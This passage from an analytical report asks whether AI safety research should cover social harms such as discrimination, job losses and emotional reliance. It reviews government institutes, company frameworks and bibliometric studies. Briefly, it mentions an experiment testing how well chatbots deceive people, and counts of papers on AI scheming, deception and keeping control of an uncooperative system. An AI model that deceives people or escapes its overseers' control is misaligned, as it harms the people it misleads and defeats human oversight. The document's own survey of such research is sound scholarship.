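The institute's programme is broader than its new name suggests. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* lists six areas of risk: cyber misuse, science that could also be used to make weapons, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience, and human influence. The institute chooses areas by asking whether the harm could be severe and widespread or threaten national security, whether advanced AI makes it worse, and whether a government-backed body is best placed to help. Under these criteria,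 the institute can work on job losses.

The institute's work on societal resilience, new in 2025, covers several harms that the companies' frameworks omit. The institute plans to track excessive reliance on AI, threats to economic stability from changes in the labour market, damage to health from unreliable answers, and the mass circulation of AI-generated content. It intends to combine usage data with interviews, case studies and field observation. It prioritises sectors where people meet AI "in ways that they cannot necessarily control or consent to". This description fits a job applicant screened by an algorithm, but the institute does not list discrimination among the harms it plans to track.

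The human influence team studies persuasion, hidden manipulation and the one-sided emotional bonds people form with chatbots. In one experiment, a player acting as a detective tries to work out another player's gender by chatting with them. The other player is told either to be honest or to deceive, and a chatbot can play either role. This lets the researchers test how well the chatbot deceives people and reads their intentions, and whether some groups are easier to deceive. The team also surveyed more than a thousand people and found that most UK respondents thought AI should not express emotions and should disclose that it is not human.

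The AI Security Institute also funds work beyond security in the narrow sense. Before its change of name, it opened a grant programme on systemic AI safety, which it defined as work on the broader societal risks of deploying AI, beyond the capabilities of individual models. After the change, its *Strengthening AI resilience* announced grants of up to £200,000 each for 20 projects, chosen from more than 300 applications. One project develops training on AI risks for trade union members, another looks at the risks when local councils adopt AI, and a third examines AI in judicial decisions. Discrimination is not one of the programme's seven themes, though researchers who study courts or hospitals may well come across it.

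The sums give a rough idea of priorities. If every project received the maximum, the 20 systemic grants would total £4 million. The AI Security Institute reports more than £15 million in grant funding overall, with no separate figure for alignment, and a budget of £66 million a year. If the £15 million includes the systemic grants, they make up about a quarter of it at most. That share is modest, but many of these projects rely on interviews and workplace studies, which usually need less money than experiments on large models.

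One defence of the decision on bias is that Britain already has equality law and regulators to enforce it, while no other public body had the staff to test a model for dangerous abilities. The argument is weaker where enforcement depends on technical knowledge that the regulators lack. Someone who suspects that a hiring system rejected them because of their accent needs evidence of how the system treats different speakers, and the institute is one of the few public bodies with the skills to produce it.

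The United States made a similar change in June 2025, when the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and directed it towards demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He objected to the earlier policy itself, whereas the British government had presented its decision mainly as a matter of focus.

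The European Union left more room for social harm, at least on paper. Its AI Act defines systemic risk broadly enough to include serious effects on public health, fundamental rights or society as a whole, if they arise from the most capable general-purpose models and can spread widely. Discrimination could meet this definition, since protection from it is a fundamental right. (Separate rules in the Act deal with particular uses, such as hiring and credit scoring.)

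The details are in a Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they are meeting their obligations. METR (2025) prepared a sample framework based on the Code. A company using it would assess four named risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It would also look for other systemic risks specific to its model. If it found one, it would have to define levels of risk, describe the safeguards for each level and explain how it decides what is acceptable. The framework could cover discrimination or job losses only if the developer chose to add them as systemic risks.

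Goldman and Kahn reported that, before the Code was final, some members of the European Parliament were concerned that a draft had replaced mandatory testing for disinformation and threats to democracy with voluntary consideration of those risks. A general process is flexible, which helps when nobody can predict the next harm, but it relies on companies to volunteer for extra work on risks that their competitors may ignore.

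OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet European and Californian requirements, covers only the four risks that the Code names. The Code therefore brought manipulation back into an OpenAI safety document, a year after the company dropped persuasion from its own framework. OpenAI defines manipulation to include election interference and campaigns to manipulate public opinion.

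However, OpenAI sets out three levels of risk for each of the other three dangers and none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory because manipulation is so new as a systemic risk, and repeats that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. This reason is a little odd, because OpenAI had tested for persuasion until 2025. When it announced the document, OpenAI (2026) added that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

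| Harm | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, 2025 | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 | Google, Frontier Safety Framework, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Thresholds | Three levels | Thresholds |
| Cyberattacks | Thresholds | Three levels | Threshold |
| AI that speeds up its own development or escapes control | Thresholds for self-improvement | Three levels, partly exploratory | Thresholds |
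| Manipulation | Dropped | Named, with no levels | Exploratory threshold |
| Emotional reliance | No threshold | Not named | Not named |
| Discrimination | No threshold | Not named | Not named |
| Job losses | No threshold | Not named | Not named |

The Governance Framework also sets a much lower bar for severe harm. It includes risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, while the Preparedness Framework's threshold is thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars. But the lower figures apply to a single incident, so they would not cover ten thousand people losing their jobs at a hundred firms over five years, however large their combined losses.

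All these frameworks also depend on companies keeping to them. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy group, told Goldman and Kahn that it was useful for companies to publish their thinking. But she worried that they might downgrade a risk just as their systems approached it, and she thought voluntary commitments "only go so far". The European and Californian rules make some commitments compulsory, but for social harms they mostly let companies decide what to commit to.

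### The Anthropic Institute

In March 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, launched a research body for social questions called the Anthropic Institute. It put one of its founders, Jack Clark, in charge and brought together three existing teams. One tests the limits of its models' abilities, one studies how people use AI, and one tracks AI's effects on jobs and the economy. The company's main argument for doing this work itself is that only the builders of advanced models have certain information about them. It promised to report candidly on what it learned and to engage with workers facing displacement and with communities unsure how to respond.

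The institute's agenda, published in May (Anthropic, 2026), has four parts: the spread of AI through the economy, threats and resilience, the effects of AI systems in use, and AI's role in research. The first part contains the most detailed questions about social harm. For instance, the institute asks how anyone will gain the experience to become a senior lawyer or analyst if AI takes over the work of paralegals and junior analysts. It also asks how much influence workers have over changes in their jobs, and how to share the gains from AI more widely. Another question is whether companies and governments could control the pace at which AI spreads through each sector, somewhat as central banks use interest rates to control inflation. The institute included this question even though an answer in favour of slowing down could cost Anthropic sales.

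The institute asks whether AI will make surveillance cheaper, more effective or both, and whether firms that can manage more centrally will have a stronger reason to monitor their workers. It also asks whether researchers can build tools to detect when people use AI for surveillance and repression. It wants to know what happens to shared beliefs when much of a population consults the same few models, and whether anyone can measure the resulting changes in opinion, writing style and ways of solving problems. Any loss would fall on the group as a whole, as with the declining dialect.

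None of the questions in Anthropic's agenda is about discrimination. The closest are about which countries and regions get access to AI, and when software agents that negotiate for people lead to equitable outcomes. Answers to these would not show a rejected loan applicant whether a model treats her neighbourhood unfairly. Anthropic gives no reason for the omission, though it describes the agenda as open to revision. One possible explanation is that the institute grew out of teams that already worked on economics, security and patterns of use, and kept their questions.

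The research has no fixed consequences either, since no finding about wages or surveillance triggers a safeguard the way a test for biological weapons does under OpenAI's framework. Anthropic says that the institute will shape its decisions, for example by leading the company to share more data or change how it releases a product, and that the findings will inform the trust that oversees its long-term mission. Anthropic also chooses the questions and holds the data. The agenda includes the question of which tools and transparency rules would let people outside the leading companies study how the public uses AI. Good answers would make the institute's other findings easier to check.

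Anthropic has committed far more money to the economic questions than Britain put into its systemic safety grants. In July 2026, Anthropic committed $200 million in *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) to outside research on how to prepare society for AI's economic effects. The five priorities are AI in the workplace, training and job placement, income support, giving workers a stake in AI-driven growth, and public investment. One proposal is a "fire drill", in which a state rapidly expands selected training programmes for its job seekers to test whether the programmes would work in a real crisis. Another is to test investment in the places most exposed to job losses, which would include the town that depends on its call centre. The fund would also pay for experiments comparing AI systems designed with workers to systems that managers impose.

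Most grants will be between $5 million and $30 million, and none will be below $1 million. At those sizes the fund would pay for between seven and forty projects. Anthropic says it learned from an earlier programme that many small grants are hard to manage at once, and it expects to have the most impact with large ones. It would also work with partners able to expand a programme of effective small pilots. It accepts proposals from universities, research institutes and non-profits that have experience running large field experiments. A tenants' association or a small union branch could therefore take part only as a partner in someone else's project, even if the project is about its own members' jobs.

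## How much published safety research studies harm to people?

Fairly little published safety research examines harm to people. In the most detailed count so far, about one in nine safety papers at major AI conferences mentioned harm to people or social groups in their abstracts, compared with more than three in four ethics papers. But such counts depend on which papers are classed as safety research, and researchers have defined it very differently.

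### Papers that mention people

The count comes from *Whose Safety?*, by Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro. They collected the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 by ten conferences: four on machine learning, three on language processing and three on ethics. They used language models to classify the papers in two stages.

In the first stage, a model put each paper into one of four classes: ethics, safety, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. If it was unsure, it had to choose ethics or safety, because the second stage could remove papers but couldn't restore them. This stage kept 8,374 papers. In the second stage, a model with longer instructions judged how central the ethical or safety concern was to each paper. Removing papers that treated it as a side note left 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers. The model also recorded what evidence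 each paper used, whether the abstract mentioned harm that AI causes to people or groups, and how it dealt with race.

The number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of accepted papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), overtaking ethics papers that year. The share of safety papers that mention harm to people barely changed, from 10.6% in 2020–22 to 11.3% in 2023–25. Over the whole period it was 11.3%, compared with 77.8% for ethics papers.

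The 11.3% figure partly measures how specific researchers are about who gets hurt. It looks very low given that one sentence about harm was enough for a paper to count, but the model did not count general phrases such as "harmful content", or catastrophic risk if the abstract mentioned no other harm. A paper on stopping a chatbot from producing "harmful outputs" would not have counted, even if its authors had racist abuse in mind.

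The share also varies a lot by subject. Only 2% of papers on interpretability, the study of how models work inside, mentioned harm to people, compared with 17% for alignment training, 22% for red-teaming and 26% for evaluations of harm and trustworthiness. Interpretability is the largest group, with 761 papers, and someone studying how a network stores facts has little reason to discuss harm to people. The share for the rest of safety research is about 16%, still far below the ethics figure.

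Safety researchers rarely collect evidence from people. Silva and Oduro found that 1.1% of safety papers included studies with people, compared with 10.5% of ethics papers, so these studies were uncommon in both fields but about ten times as common in ethics. Most papers in both fields relied on automated metrics (93.8% in safety and 68.5% in ethics). Few used evidence from systems in use (0.8% and 4.8%) or included audits of a system (0.4% and 4.9%).

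Some social harms get little attention in both fields. Of the 4,226 ethics papers, only 58 were mainly about labour or data work, and 25 about AI in the public sector. Economists and political scientists publish much of their work on these subjects elsewhere, so the figures reflect computer science conferences more than research as a whole.

Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and six of those mention it only as an attribute in a dataset. Of the other two, one presents an interpretability method for image generators and applies it to bias, and the other draws on Indigenous ideas about knowledge to discuss controlling very advanced AI. None of the eight names Black communities. Silva and Oduro connect this absence to a philosophical argument about whose well-being the field treats as the well-being of humanity.

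### How reliable the labels are

To check the labels, Silva and Oduro ran a second language model, from a different family, on samples of the same papers. The two models agreed 85% of the time on whether an abstract mentioned social harm. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, so Silva and Oduro also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

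Kappa is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance would predict, and 1 when they always agree. For mentions of social harm, the raters agreed 85% of the time and kappa was 0.70. This implies that they would have agreed about 50% of the time by chance, since (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70.

The models also agreed 85% of the time on whether the ethical or safety concern was central enough to keep a paper, but kappa for this question was only 0.46. Most papers passed this test, so two raters could agree about 72% of the time by chance. Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to lopsided labels, was 0.79. The number of safety papers is therefore less certain than the share of them that mention harm.

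One of the two researchers then reviewed 131 labels that the models disagreed on and agreed with the study's label in 96 cases. Nobody checked the papers that both models labeled the same way, and two language models may well make the same mistakes. Still, errors would have to be very common, and mostly in one direction, to close the gap between 11% and 78%.

### What the definition decides

The definition of safety matters more than the mistakes. Silva and Oduro deliberately limit the word to the dangers of highly capable systems, because companies use it that way in their frontier safety frameworks. A paper on social bias in language models goes into the ethics class unless it treats bias mainly as a safety problem of advanced models.

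If a paper found that a chatbot gives worse legal advice to people who write in African American English, this rule would normally class it as ethics. Safety papers therefore seldom discuss race partly because of how the rule sorts papers. The 11.3% is also partly a result of the rule, which moves many papers about a very common social harm out of the safety class before anyone counts them.

Silva and Oduro acknowledge the problem with race, so they rely on three measures that they consider unaffected by the way papers are classed: the share of safety papers that discuss race, the vocabulary abstracts use for racial harm, and the conferences that publish research focused on race.

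The place of publication is the most convincing of these because it doesn't depend on how safety is defined. Machine-learning conferences published 76.5% of all the papers but only 11.8% of the 254 that focused on race. The three ethics conferences published 2.5% of all the papers and 55% of those on race. The count misses any race-focused papers that the first stage classed as reliability or general machine learning.

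How often safety papers engage with race seems to depend on how papers are labeled, because someone has to decide which ones are safety papers before counting them. The evidence from vocabulary is somewhat better. Only three of the 254 papers described racial harm in safety terms, and even papers on harm caused by safety methods, such as toxicity filters, used the language of ethics. The model coded vocabulary separately from class, but its instructions included the class already assigned to the paper, which could have influenced its coding.

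The definition of safety can greatly change which papers are counted. Roytburg and Miller also had a language model sort conference papers, but they counted robustness, uncertainty and explainability as safety. For the 4,317 papers that appeared in both studies, Silva and Oduro agreed with 81.1% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics labels, but put only 27.3% of the 1,882 papers labeled safety into their own safety class. Most of the others went to reliability or general machine learning, and 9.6% went to ethics.

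A broader definition of safety research makes the field look less focused on human extinction. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for AI papers with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". After screening, they kept 383 papers published up to November 2023. The most common risk in these papers was noise and outliers, where a model fails because its data are messy or unusual. They also mapped which terms appeared together in titles and abstracts, and the largest cluster concerned people and society, including trust and accountability.

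In Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh uses the review to argue that equating safety with preventing extinction sidelines engineers who are already fixing brittle systems. The review supports that argument, but it is weaker evidence that the wider field studies social harm. Its eight types of risk include adversarial attacks, unsafe exploration and a lack of monitoring, but not discrimination, lost work or emotional dependence. Words such as "trust" may come from the opening lines of a paper that is otherwise about testing a robot in a simulator. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also left out papers that were too specific to one application, which would probably exclude a study of a particular hiring system.

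### Catastrophic risks are rare as well

Of the 2,182 conference papers on safety in *Whose Safety?*, 28, or 1.3%, were mainly about dangers that feature heavily in the public case for AI safety. Fourteen were about scheming and deception, 11 about tests for dangerous capabilities, two about keeping control of an uncooperative system and one about biological risk. These counts don't support the idea that safety researchers neglect discrimination because they are busy with biological weapons and rogue AI.

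Of the papers, 72% study how a model works (interpretability), how to attack it (red-teaming) or how to train it (alignment training). Harm of any kind goes unmentioned in 37% of the abstracts.

The figure of 28 probably understates the interest in catastrophic risk. Each paper was counted under one main subject, so a paper about tricking a model into giving instructions for a weapon would probably count as red-teaming. Many interpretability researchers also hope their methods will reveal whether a system is deceiving its operators. But if indirect work counts toward catastrophic risk, it should count toward social harm too. A red-teaming paper, for example, may test for hate speech as well as weapons instructions.

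### Who works with whom

Safety researchers could still learn about social harms by working with people who study them. Roytburg and Miller measured how often this happens by building a network of co-authors. They began with 102,329 conference papers and used keywords and a language model to find those on safety or ethics. They left out everyone with only one paper in the sample, which reduced 20,690 authors to 4,564, and linked any two researchers who had written a paper together.

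The 83.1% figure mentioned earlier measures homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. It is the share of links that join two people from the same field. The shares for each field are lower (73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics) because a link between the fields counts only once in the overall total but also counts in each field's own total. For every 100 links between the fields, these figures imply about 277 within safety and 215 within ethics, so 492 of the 592 links, or 83.1%, join people from the same field.

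Roytburg and Miller compared the real network with two kinds of artificial network. They made one by shuffling the labels "safety" and "ethics" among the authors, and the other by rearranging the links while keeping each author's number of links the same. The real network was significantly more divided than either.

However, some of the division comes from the method. Authors got their labels from the keywords in their papers, so two people who always write together get the same label whatever they write about. Shuffling the labels removes this effect from the artificial networks but not from the real one, so the comparison can't correct for it.

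Roytburg and Miller also describe the 83.1% as collaborations between people who work exclusively on one field, which can't be quite right. Coauthors share their paper's keywords, so if every author had worked on only one field, no paper could link the two. People with mixed records make up just over half of the network, and the calculation must have assigned at least some of them to one field.

Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between safety and ethics research depends on a few well-connected authors. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, were on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors linking a safety researcher to an ethics researcher, and the best-connected 5% were on 88.1%. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors from the network, homophily rose to 90.7%.

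But in a network with a few very prolific authors, most chains will pass through them. When the labels were shuffled, the top 1% were still on 52.9% of the chains. Contact between safety and ethics depends on a few people, but only slightly more than contact between any two groups in this network would.

The distances between researchers also suggest a milder division. Within five steps, 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher were connected, compared with an expected 21.5% if the labels had been random. For pairs of ethics researchers, the figure was 15.0%, so they are apparently scattered among themselves as well as separated from safety researchers. Within seven steps, the difference between mixed pairs and the average for pairs within a field was one percentage point and no longer statistically significant.

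Co-authorship is also a strict measure of contact between researchers. A safety researcher can change an experiment because of a study on bias in medical software without ever meeting the people who did it. Roytburg and Miller accept that co-authorship misses this kind of influence.

### What the fields write about each other

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked for such influence in 3,555 papers, about half from AI ethics and half from AI safety. The ethics papers are all those published at FAccT and AIES from 2018 to July 2025. The safety papers come from their earlier review, with added papers and preprints from 35 laboratories and other organisations, and from individual researchers.

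A language model read the full text of nearly every paper and scored it from 1 to 4 on two scales. Engagement meant how directly the paper discussed the other field's positions. Integration meant how far it brought the two fields' concerns into one framework. High and low scores on the two scales give four modes of engagement:

- **Disengagement**, with low scores on both, covers 95.4% of the papers.
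- **Compartmentalised coexistence** covers 72 papers that bring the fields' concerns together without discussing their disagreements.
- **Critical bridging** covers 59 papers that discuss the disagreements and also look for shared problems or methods.
- **Radical confrontation** covers 32 papers that discuss the other field mainly to reject its approach. One example is the argument that fears about losing control of AI assume abilities that systems in use often lack.

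The 95.4% figure reflects a high standard for engagement. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement in general as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but they also assign this mode to papers that had no reason to discuss them, such as a study of error rates in credit scoring. A safety paper that measured fairness would still get the lowest engagement score if it said nothing about ethics as a field. The result is therefore much better evidence of how rarely researchers debate the other field's positions than of how often they study harm.

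The scores are also uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers by hand: all 172 that the model had first placed in one of the three rare modes, and 100 of the disengaged ones. Their agreement with the model was low at first, with a kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and revised their own scores where the reasons convinced them, so the later figures are not fully independent. Each mistake among the 100 disengaged papers would represent about 34 in the full set. A few mistakes would noticeably change the number of bridging papers but hardly affect the 95.4%.

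Safety papers mention ethics more often than ethics papers mention safety, but usually only in passing. Three quarters of the ethics papers never mention safety, and 60% of the safety papers never mention ethics. Ethics papers are more than four times as likely to be confrontational (1.48% against 0.34%), while safety papers are about twice as likely to be classed as coexistence (2.71% against 1.36%) or bridging (2.14% against 1.19%). All of these categories are small, and the confrontational one contains only 26 ethics papers and six safety papers.

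Researchers who discuss the other field do so mainly when writing about value alignment, the question of which values an AI system should follow and how it can learn them. About 31% of bridging papers and 31% of confrontational papers cover moral reasoning, compared with only 10% of disengaged papers. The difference is similar for reward modelling, which trains a system to predict what people will approve of. Bridging papers use such methods to work on whose values a system should learn, while confrontational papers question whether anyone can combine disputed values into a single target.

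About a fifth of the disengaged papers study technical robustness, but none of the bridging or confrontational papers do.

Papers in the three rare modes name discrimination as a risk more often than disengaged papers do (42% to 50%, compared with 35%), but they less often offer ways to measure or reduce unfairness (18% to 25%, compared with 30%). The individual differences are not statistically significant, so this is only a hint that people who argue across the divide talk about discrimination more than they work on it.

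Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that the text of safety papers has become more similar to that of ethics papers over the years. Safety researchers could be taking up ethical subjects. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that the cause may also be that more researchers now write with the same AI tools.

### Research that the counts miss

The studies cover different parts of the literature, so their percentages can't simply be set side by side.

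| Study | What counts as safety | What it measures | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Whose Safety?* | Misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe in highly capable systems | What abstracts mention | Full texts, workshops, journals, preprints, company reports |
| Roytburg and Miller | The same subjects plus robustness, uncertainty and explainability | Who writes with whom | Journals, preprints, company reports, influence through reading |
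| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026 | Their earlier review plus work from selected organisations and researchers | Whether papers discuss the other field | Online forums, ethics papers from other conferences |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025 | Mostly peer-reviewed papers on safe, robust or aligned AI | Types of risk and method | Most preprints, anything after November 2023 |

The omissions matter because AI companies do much of their safety research in-house. OpenAI's routine tests for emotional reliance, for example, would not appear in *Whose Safety?* unless someone published them in a paper at one of the ten conferences. The same is true of most tests for dangerous capabilities, which may be another reason the study found so few papers on them.

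*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) counts papers from three leading developers, so it misses unpublished research and anything a company shares in another form, such as a blog post. A company may withhold results because competitors could use them, or because its researchers don't want to spend weeks writing a paper. People outside the companies can't tell whether including the missing work would raise or lower the share of research concerned with social harm.

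The papers that companies publish seem to be moving away from social harm. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five AI companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. They found that company researchers increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, and gave less attention to problems that arise in use, such as bias. Strauss and colleagues count bias as part of safety and reliability, so the decline can't result from classifying papers on bias as ethics instead.

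They also found large gaps in research on healthcare, finance, misinformation, and persuasive or addictive features. They recommend giving outside researchers more access to data from systems in use. Some harms can't be studied without this access. A university team can test a public chatbot for bias by sending it thousands of questions, but to find out how many people have become dependent on it, the team would need records that only the company has.

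## Should preventing social harms count as AI safety?

There is a good argument that research on social harms should count as AI safety, but it doesn't settle how much of the field's time and money those harms should get. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini give the most careful version of this argument. They think the question matters because a field's boundary affects what its members read, whose work they take seriously and which experts politicians consult. For example, ministers who don't see a researcher on biased lending software as a safety expert probably won't invite her to discussions of AI safety.

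### The argument for a broad definition

Harding and Kirk-Giannini use a method called conceptual engineering. A dictionary editor asks how people use a word, whereas a conceptual engineer asks what the word is for and which meaning would serve that purpose best. Feminist philosophers have used a form of the method to propose new accounts of gender, hoping that better concepts would help to end an injustice. For AI safety, the argument runs as follows:

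1. Many researchers say that AI safety means preventing harm from AI, but in practice they often use the term for only some of those harms.
2. A good definition should explain what the field's central projects have in common, and using it should help to reduce harm from AI.
3. On the broad definition, AI safety is all research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from the development and use of AI systems. This explains what the projects have in common better than any other definition.
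4. The broad definition would also do more to reduce harm.
5. The field should therefore adopt it, and treat work on bias, privacy and economic harm as safety research.

Philosophers distinguish the manifest concept, which people think they are using, from the operative concept, which actually guides how they use a word. To show that the two differ for "AI safety", Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote mission statements and introductions to the field. The founders of the AI Alignment Forum, a website where safety researchers discuss their work, say they created it above all because misaligned AI may be the greatest risk civilisation has ever faced. One guide for newcomers uses "AI safety" interchangeably with "AGI safety", which concerns artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking. These examples show that an influential group uses the term narrowly, but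 the review of peer-reviewed papers described earlier suggests that many researchers don't.

A defender of the narrow usage could answer that "AGI safety" names a specialism, like cardiology. Harding and Kirk-Giannini anticipate this and say they object to any separate discipline devoted to existential risk, whatever people call it. That makes their claim harder to defend, because a hospital can have a cardiology department without anyone concluding that patients with broken legs don't matter. A separate department would do damage only if the health minister consulted no doctors except cardiologists. Harding and Kirk-Giannini seem to fear that roughly this has happened with AI.

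Harding and Kirk-Giannini have better evidence for the claim about what safety projects have in common. Most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models, and researchers who attack a model or study its inner workings use much the same methods whatever harm they have in mind. Language models write both hate speech and instructions for bombs because they learned from text containing both. A definition limited to future catastrophes would leave out much of the work that everybody already calls safety research. They also reject the idea that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that identifies hazards in engineered systems and estimates how likely they are. That definition would exclude philosophical work on whether intelligent agents in general have reasons to seek power, which has been central to the field.

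Still, a shared aim unites a field only loosely. Brake designers, town planners and lung specialists all help to prevent harm from cars, but they share few methods and don't go to the same conferences. Yet public health is also united largely by a shared aim. It includes epidemiologists, sewage engineers and the lawyers who draft smoking bans, and treating them as one field is useful because a city with a limited budget has to choose between their proposals. A government deciding which AI risks to work on faces a similar choice.

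To argue that the broad definition would reduce more harm, Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three imaginary research communities. The first chooses projects and consults experts purely according to how much each is likely to reduce harm from AI. The second considers only future catastrophes, and the third considers only engineering methods. Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect the first community to do best, because the other two rule out useful projects and experts before looking at their merits. They add that a narrow definition rewards people who already accept its premises. Two teams could run nearly the same experiment on today's models, and only the team that linked its results to future superhuman systems would get credit for safety research. Companies could also talk about safety in the narrow sense while resisting effective regulation.

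The comparison is less fair than it looks because Harding and Kirk-Giannini stipulate that the unrestricted community chooses on merit alone, which almost guarantees that it does best. Real funders follow fashions and react to the news. The important question is whether these funders would prevent more harm in a broad field or a narrow one, and nobody can answer it from the definitions.

### Four objections

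A common objection to a broad definition of AI safety is that a field covering everything gives researchers no guidance. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that the broad definition excludes research on whether anyone has the right to exercise power through AI, on justice for people whom AI has already harmed, and on new forms of political representation that AI might make possible. For example, a tool that tells a rejected loan applicant why the bank's system turned her down need not be safety research if its purpose is to help her challenge the decision rather than to prevent future errors. These exclusions keep the definition from being trivial, but they also leave out work on the right to challenge such decisions, which many people who study lending care about.

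The definition also covers only what belongs to the field, and priorities within it still have to be decided on merit. This is a fair reply, but the merits are hard to compare. Public health officials can compare a vaccine with a smoking ban by counting the years of healthy life each would add. Nobody has a similar unit for comparing an image search that demeans Black women's hair with a model that slightly raises the risk of a pandemic, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini don't propose one.

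Other critics accept that preventing social harms is part of AI safety but think that catastrophes should come first because of their scale. *Whose Safety?* quotes Max Tegmark, a cofounder of the Future of Life Institute: "once we're all extinct, you know, all these other issues cease to even matter". This is true, but how much to spend on preventing extinction still depends on how much a project lowers the risk. Suppose a disaster would kill a billion people and a project lowers its probability by one in a million. The project saves a thousand lives on average, more than a project that is certain to save 500. If the true reduction is one in ten million, it saves only a hundred on average. Nobody can measure reductions that small, so the ranking depends on a guess. People who also count the future generations that extinction would prevent get far larger figures from the same guess.

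Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that the broad definition only removes the automatic priority of work on catastrophes. They say funders should still prefer such work if it does more to reduce harm, though they suspect it won't. But automatic priority can be useful. A town council that compares flood defences with potholes on their merits every year may never build the defences, because people complain about potholes every week. If preparing for unprecedented disasters is as easy to put off as building flood defences, it makes sense to reserve some money for it. The council can do that and still be responsible for potholes. Likewise, AI safety funders can protect a budget for work on catastrophes without excluding social harms from the field, so scale and neglect are better reasons for a protected budget than for a narrow definition.

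A more practical objection is that different harms need different skills. An engineer can use the same software to filter racist abuse and nerve agent recipes out of a model's training data, but she needs someone who knows how the group in question talks to judge whether a sentence is abuse, and a chemist to judge whether a recipe would work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh see advantages in dividing the labour, as when one group handles fairness and another handles alignment. People with different values can then form broad coalitions without settling their disagreements, and separate lines of inquiry preserve a variety of ideas that a forced merger might dilute. The drawback is that the groups miss problems on the border between their fields and reinvent each other's tools.

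Most of Harding and Kirk-Giannini's recommendations are compatible with specialisation. They want researchers who study toxic output to follow work on how models function internally, and those who study deception by AI to learn from research on misinformation. Their proposal that AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams is more doubtful, because a single team whose head came from one tradition could easily neglect the other.

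The last objection is political. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, published *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) in the week when Britain excluded bias and freedom of speech from its AI institute's remit. The Center thought that some people had come to associate AI safety with matters such as emotional harm, which it called a highly partisan issue. If so, researchers who worry about loss of control have a reason to avoid disputes over discrimination, because a change of government could end both kinds of work.

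The British case supports this only in part. According to the Center for AI Policy, the institute kept two social harms, fraud and child sexual abuse, in its scope. So the trouble seems to come from particular disputes about equality and speech, not from social harm in general. The Center also feared that a focus on misuse would crowd out work on systems that malfunction, and compared that focus to worrying about who is flying a plane while ignoring whether the plane is safe. However, the institute's research agenda kept an area for autonomous systems.

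Harding and Kirk-Giannini can't dismiss the objection as merely tactical, because they judge a definition by whether it helps to reduce harm, and one that cost a public institute its funding could fail that test. They discuss only the opposite danger, that companies will hide behind a narrow definition. One solution is to decide separately what counts as AI safety and who works on it. A government could recognise discrimination by AI as a safety problem and still give the job to its equality regulator. NVIDIA does something similar internally. According to *Whose Safety?*, its framework sends cases of unlawful discrimination at scale to an independent AI ethics committee for mandatory review.

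### The turbines in Memphis

xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk founded, has used gas turbines to power its data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and people living nearby have objected to the air pollution. Gas turbines produce nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help to form smog. Is work on cleaner turbines AI safety research?

Under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition, preventing some social harms counts as AI safety. The definition covers harm from the development of AI, including the environmental damage from training mentioned earlier, so it would include a team's effort to cut the exhaust in Memphis to protect the neighbours.

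But suppose an engineer at a turbine manufacturer invents a burner that halves emissions for any customer. Her aim has nothing to do with AI, so her work isn't AI safety research, even if xAI buys the burner and the air in Memphis improves. The same work would have counted if the Memphis team had done it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini complain that a narrow definition lets only one of two similar experiments qualify because of how the researchers describe their work. Their own definition has much the same problem, because it also sorts research by its aim.

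Counting only harms that depend on something special about AI would exclude too much. It would exclude the turbines in Memphis, because an aluminium smelter with the same turbines would pollute the air just as much. But it would also exclude biased lending systems, because a prejudiced clerk can turn down loan applicants because of their race without any software. People treat these systems as a problem of AI because one system can repeat the clerk's decision thousands of times, and demand for AI is likewise the reason the turbines are in Memphis.

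It is more useful to ask who could reduce the pollution. Combustion engineers know how to clean the turbines' exhaust, and air-quality regulators can limit it. Someone who studies the inner workings of language models can't help with either. But AI researchers do know how much computing a model needs, whether a smaller model would do, and whether the company could train it at another site or when the grid has spare power. It seems sensible for a safety assessment of the model to include harm to neighbours' lungs, and for safety researchers to work on those computing questions while turbine engineers work on the exhaust.

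### Catastrophe by accumulation

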